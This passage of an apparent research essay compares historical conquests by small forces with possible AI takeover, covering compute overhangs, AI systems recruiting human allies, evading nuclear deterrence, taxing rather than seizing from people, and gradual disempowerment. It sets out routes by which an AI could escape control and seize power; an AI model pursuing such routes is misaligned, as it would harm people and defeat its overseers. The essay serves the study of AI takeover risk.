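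Kokotajlo credits technology for part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, so he also credits strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks the conquistadors had learned from earlier expeditions. His cases therefore support the claim that a modest lead in technology can be enough for a side with better strategy and diplomacy, but not that a side can win with no lead at all. Some military historians think the lead in Mexico and Peru was huge, because the Spaniards had horses, steel and disciplined formations. Kokotajlo answers that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

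He mentions Alexander and Chinggis Khan but sets them aside because a single conqueror may just have been very skilled or very lucky. Three conquerors from the same corner of Europe within a generation are harder to explain that way. When he began writing, he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro. He predicted a similar case elsewhere, then found Albuquerque. This is a reasonable test, but he was looking for another success, and the three cases aren't independent if Pizarro copied Cortés.

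Luck is a plausible explanation for the success of Alexander, who died undefeated after eleven years of war. It is less plausible for the Mongols and the early Muslims, who kept winning for decades under many different commanders.

### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett and others objected that the conquests of the Americas were due to disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro's campaign, and their deaths started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also struck the Aztec capital before Cortés's final assault. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading several histories.

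His main reply is that the Spaniards would have been hopelessly outnumbered even if disease had killed nine people in ten. Barnett thinks this reply treats a devastated society as a smaller version of a healthy one, when it may also have lost its commanders, its harvest and its ability to act together. Barnett is right, but Cortés had already seized the Aztec emperor and won important allies before smallpox arrived, and Albuquerque had no help from disease.

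Alexander's conquest of Persia is a better answer to the objection than any of the conquistadors' victories, because no epidemic or long war had weakened Persia before he invaded. But he had some 40,000 trained men and the support of a kingdom. Disease helped the conquerors most in the cases where a few hundred people overthrew an empire.

### The Mongols and the overhang

Some writers on AI risk use the Mongols to illustrate an overhang, a stock of unprotected resources that a newcomer with the right combination of abilities could seize quickly. In this account, Eurasia around 1200 was full of farmers, horses and land that nobody could defend against a large, well-led cavalry army. The army had to be large to begin with, because ten thousand mounted archers could live off what they took and keep growing, while ten could not.

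This account handles the details poorly. The Mongols' main enemies were large empires with armies of their own, and steppe riders had used stirrups and composite bows for centuries. Critics therefore reply that the new thing in 1206 was a few exceptionally good leaders, and that the Mongols lost their advantage when those leaders died. The later Mongol victories count against this reply too.

Leadership may have been the last thing missing, as defenders of the overhang can argue, but then nobody could have measured the overhang in advance. An observer in 1190 could have noticed that steppe armies had often beaten farming states, but would have had little reason to expect that Temüjin would unite the steppe, rather than Toghrul or no one.

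For AI, the equivalent overhang might be poorly protected computers, which a system could take over to run more copies of itself. This overhang is easier to measure than the Mongol one because people can test how easily AI agents break into computers, and they can shrink it by fixing the weaknesses they find.

### Ten victories in a row

Suppose a force loses 10 percent of its men in each battle and leaves another 5 percent behind as garrisons, but recruits 25 percent from the people it has beaten. It grows by 10 percent with each victory and is 2.6 times its original size after ten. If it could recruit only 10 percent, it would shrink by 5 percent each time and be at 60 percent of its original size after ten victories.

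The numbers are invented, but they show why a small advantage can have enormous results. One commenter in the same discussion would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' assets that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they beat empires about ten thousand times their size. Another suggested that once each victory provides the resources for the next, the size of a conquest depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. Differences in wealth can also far exceed differences in ability, since the richest people aren't a million times cleverer than average.

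Growth helps only a force that keeps winning. In the last row of this table, the chance of victory starts at 70 percent and rises by three percentage points after each win, because the force is getting stronger.

| Chance of winning each battle | Chance of winning the first five | Chance of winning all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 70%, rising to 97% | 25% | 16% |

Even when victories make later ones easier, most would-be conquerors fail early, while still too obscure for anyone to write much about them. Alexander nearly died in his first battle in Asia, and Temüjin was down to 2,600 men three years before he became Chinggis Khan.

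Studying only unbeaten commanders makes them look better than they were. If ten brilliant commanders each had a 90 percent chance of winning any battle, and a thousand ordinary ones had a 70 percent chance, three or four of the brilliant ones and about 28 of the ordinary ones would be unbeaten after ten battles. A historian who concluded that all the unbeaten commanders were brilliant would be wrong about nearly nine in ten of them.

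A fair test would compare successful conquerors with those who tried and failed. When someone at the talk asked Kokotajlo about failed conquistadors, he guessed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and pointed out that there were no other empires there as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. That is a fair point about the Americas, but it is a guess and doesn't cover failures elsewhere.

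Many other contenders failed in the periods around the three older conquests. Jamukha and Toghrul had much the same horsemen and weapons as Temüjin, and Musaylima, like Muhammad, claimed to be a prophet, but all three were defeated. The Avars failed to take Constantinople, and Jalal al-Din never rebuilt his father's empire. These few cases can't give a success rate, but they suggest that a mobile, loyal force from the edge of a rich region usually didn't conquer it.

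The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can win quickly, but poor evidence of how often this happens. A low success rate would be less reassuring if there were many AI takeover attempts. If each had a 3 percent chance of success, 25 independent attempts would have about a 53 percent chance of producing at least one takeover. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would presumably strengthen their defences after any failed attempt they noticed.

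### Which advantages AI systems would have

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The conquests are evidence about how a small force grows, but they can't show that an AI system would want power or would escape its developers' control. Even in how they grow, AI systems would be in a different position from the conquerors.

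| What helped the conquerors | How they got it | What AI systems would have or need |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Hostages, pay, faith, appointed commanders | Copies may need none of these if they share a goal, but nobody can assume that they do |
| Speed | Spare horses, relay stations | Much faster than people at anything done on computers, no faster at moving troops or fuel |
| Intelligence | Merchants, envoys, captives | Could read huge amounts of stolen or public data, if they had access |
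| Surrender | Massacres, mild treaties | Would need people to believe their threats and promises |
| Borrowed skills | Foreign engineers, sailors and cavalry | Know much of the theory already, but need people or robots for physical work |
| Weakened rivals | War, plague, quarrels at court | Couldn't arrange a long war easily, but could exploit rivalry between states or companies |

Surrender is the least certain of these. A Mongol promise worked only if the city thought the Mongols would keep it, and people would have no record for judging whether an AI system would keep its promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that advanced AI could make promises that others can check, for example by verifiably restricting what an automated army can do. An AI system with that ability could offer more credible terms than Tolui did at Merv. But people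 would need to understand the system well to check such a promise, and that understanding might also allow them to control it.

The conquistadors needed local allies because there were so few of them, and an AI system might also need human allies. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but by then the advisers make the real decisions and use the people who obey them against those who don't. The allies wouldn't have to know they were betraying humanity. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to fight their old enemy, the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with Tlaxcala.

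### Nuclear weapons and human hands

Nuclear weapons make an open war of conquest much less attractive than it was in any of the historical cases. Darius could do nothing to Macedon after he lost at Gaugamela, but a government with nuclear weapons could still destroy its enemy's cities after losing every battle. A conqueror can therefore no longer beat states one after another and expect the last few to surrender without retaliating.

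Nuclear deterrence protects people less well against an AI system that has no territory. If the system ran in data centres spread over many countries, a government would have to bomb its allies or its own territory to hit them. Deterrence also requires a government to know that it is under attack and by whom. New technology could weaken deterrence further. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, and that its rivals might attack before the defence was ready. But an AI system that relied on missile defence would be winning through better equipment, so the conquests wouldn't be a precedent for it.

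Physical work is a second obstacle. The Mongols could make prisoners carry rocks, but an AI system needs people to repair power lines until robots can do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could eventually replace manual workers throughout industry, but they estimate that only about 10,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. Production would reach 10 million a year in about ten years if it doubled every year, or in about five if it doubled every six months. A takeover before then would depend on people doing the work, whether the system paid, deceived or threatened them.

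Soldiers matter even more than repairmen, because dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an army of drones and robots could be perfectly loyal to one ruler. It could instead be loyal to the AI system that runs it. The Mamluks set a precedent when they seized Egypt from the rulers who had bought them for their loyalty.

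### Defenders with AI of their own

The Mongols did worst against enemies who could fight as they did, such as the Mamluks, and the Song began copying Mongol trebuchets within a year. Similarly, people defending themselves against one AI system would probably have other AI systems to help them. This leads to a more careful version of the claim about the rest of the world combined, which is that no AI project could get far ahead because its rivals together would make more discoveries than it did.

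Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replies that a project can lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. Each project can use all published work plus its own secrets, so the one with the most secrets is ahead. He put the chance at 30 percent or more that one project could gain a decisive lead even if progress were gradual, provided it was ten to a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, he argues, a lead of four months to three years could be worth as much as a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution.

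The more the projects keep secret, the larger the lead becomes. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and nine rivals make 10 each. If nobody publishes, the leader is 8 discoveries ahead after four years, and a rival needs almost ten months to catch up. If everyone publishes three quarters of their discoveries, the leader is only 2 ahead, and each rival gains 79 discoveries a year, so it catches up in about nine days. Kokotajlo's reply works only if the leading projects stop sharing most of what they learn and prevent leaks. He expects them to manage this for long enough, and notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain, however, failed to keep its early industrial technology secret.

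Defenders' AI systems would help only if they stayed on the defenders' side. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well even while they compete, and points to the conquistadors, who fought each other throughout. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him, then recruited the survivors. But the Spaniards shared a language, a religion and a king, and had good reasons to side with each other against the Aztecs. AI systems trained by different companies for different purposes might have no such reasons. They could end up fighting on both sides, as Christian Arabs did at the Yarmuk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated readily, but nearly all were copies of one model with one goal.

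### Tribute instead of plunder

Even an AI system that could take everything might do better by trading. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a selfish system that can either seize all that people have or tax them. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything at once, s what it gets each year afterwards from people who no longer see a point in working, and T its yearly income from a moderate tax. If it values next year's income at δ times this year's, it prefers to tax when

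δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, it taxes people if δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they don't die of old age, and warns that training them to care only about the short term could make them more destructive. Yelü Chucai made a similar case to the Mongol ruler Ögedei, persuading him that Kaifeng was worth more with its people alive.

The result depends on Thompson's assumption that T is larger than s, which means that people are worth taxing. If the system could replace the people with machines that brought in 50 a year, s would be 50 and no value of δ below 1 would make it prefer the tax. Thompson replies that people would still be cheaper for simple work, because the system's computers would be more productive on other tasks. That may hold for a while, but people also need food, as well as land and energy that machines could use.

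Thompson's model is mostly about how an AI ruler would treat its subjects. A system that taxes people who can't refuse has already taken over. The model gives a reason to doubt takeover in only one case, where people can still punish theft and the system therefore prefers to trade.

### Losing control without a conquest

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that AI systems would need to conquer anyone. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems paid most of the taxes and ran the police and the army, a government could ignore its people, who could no longer strike or rebel effectively. People might still vote, but officials would increasingly rely on AI systems to write and explain the laws.

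People could lose control to AI without any system planning it, and we can learn little about this from the Mongol conquests. The caliphs' growing reliance on Turkish slave soldiers is a closer parallel, because the caliphs handed over their military power through a series of choices that each seemed sensible. This took generations, so it is better evidence for a slow loss of control than for a fast takeover. But a slow loss of control could also lead to a fast takeover, since an AI system would find it much easier to seize a state that had already handed it the army.

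### Rulers who can be copied

Succession disputes led to civil wars in all three empires. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among the causes of instability in past regimes. An AI ruler, or a human ruler who left instructions to loyal AI systems, could avoid this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that stores a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its workers with fresh copies of it.

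Copying solves only part of the problem. The caliphate kept losing provinces even when nobody disputed who was caliph, because governors controlled their own taxes and troops. Copies that controlled separate factories and armies for years might also develop different goals, unless something kept resetting them. But an AI that never changed would eventually fall behind rivals that did. If it built a more capable replacement, it would have to trust that the new system shared its goals, the same problem its human developers had faced with it.
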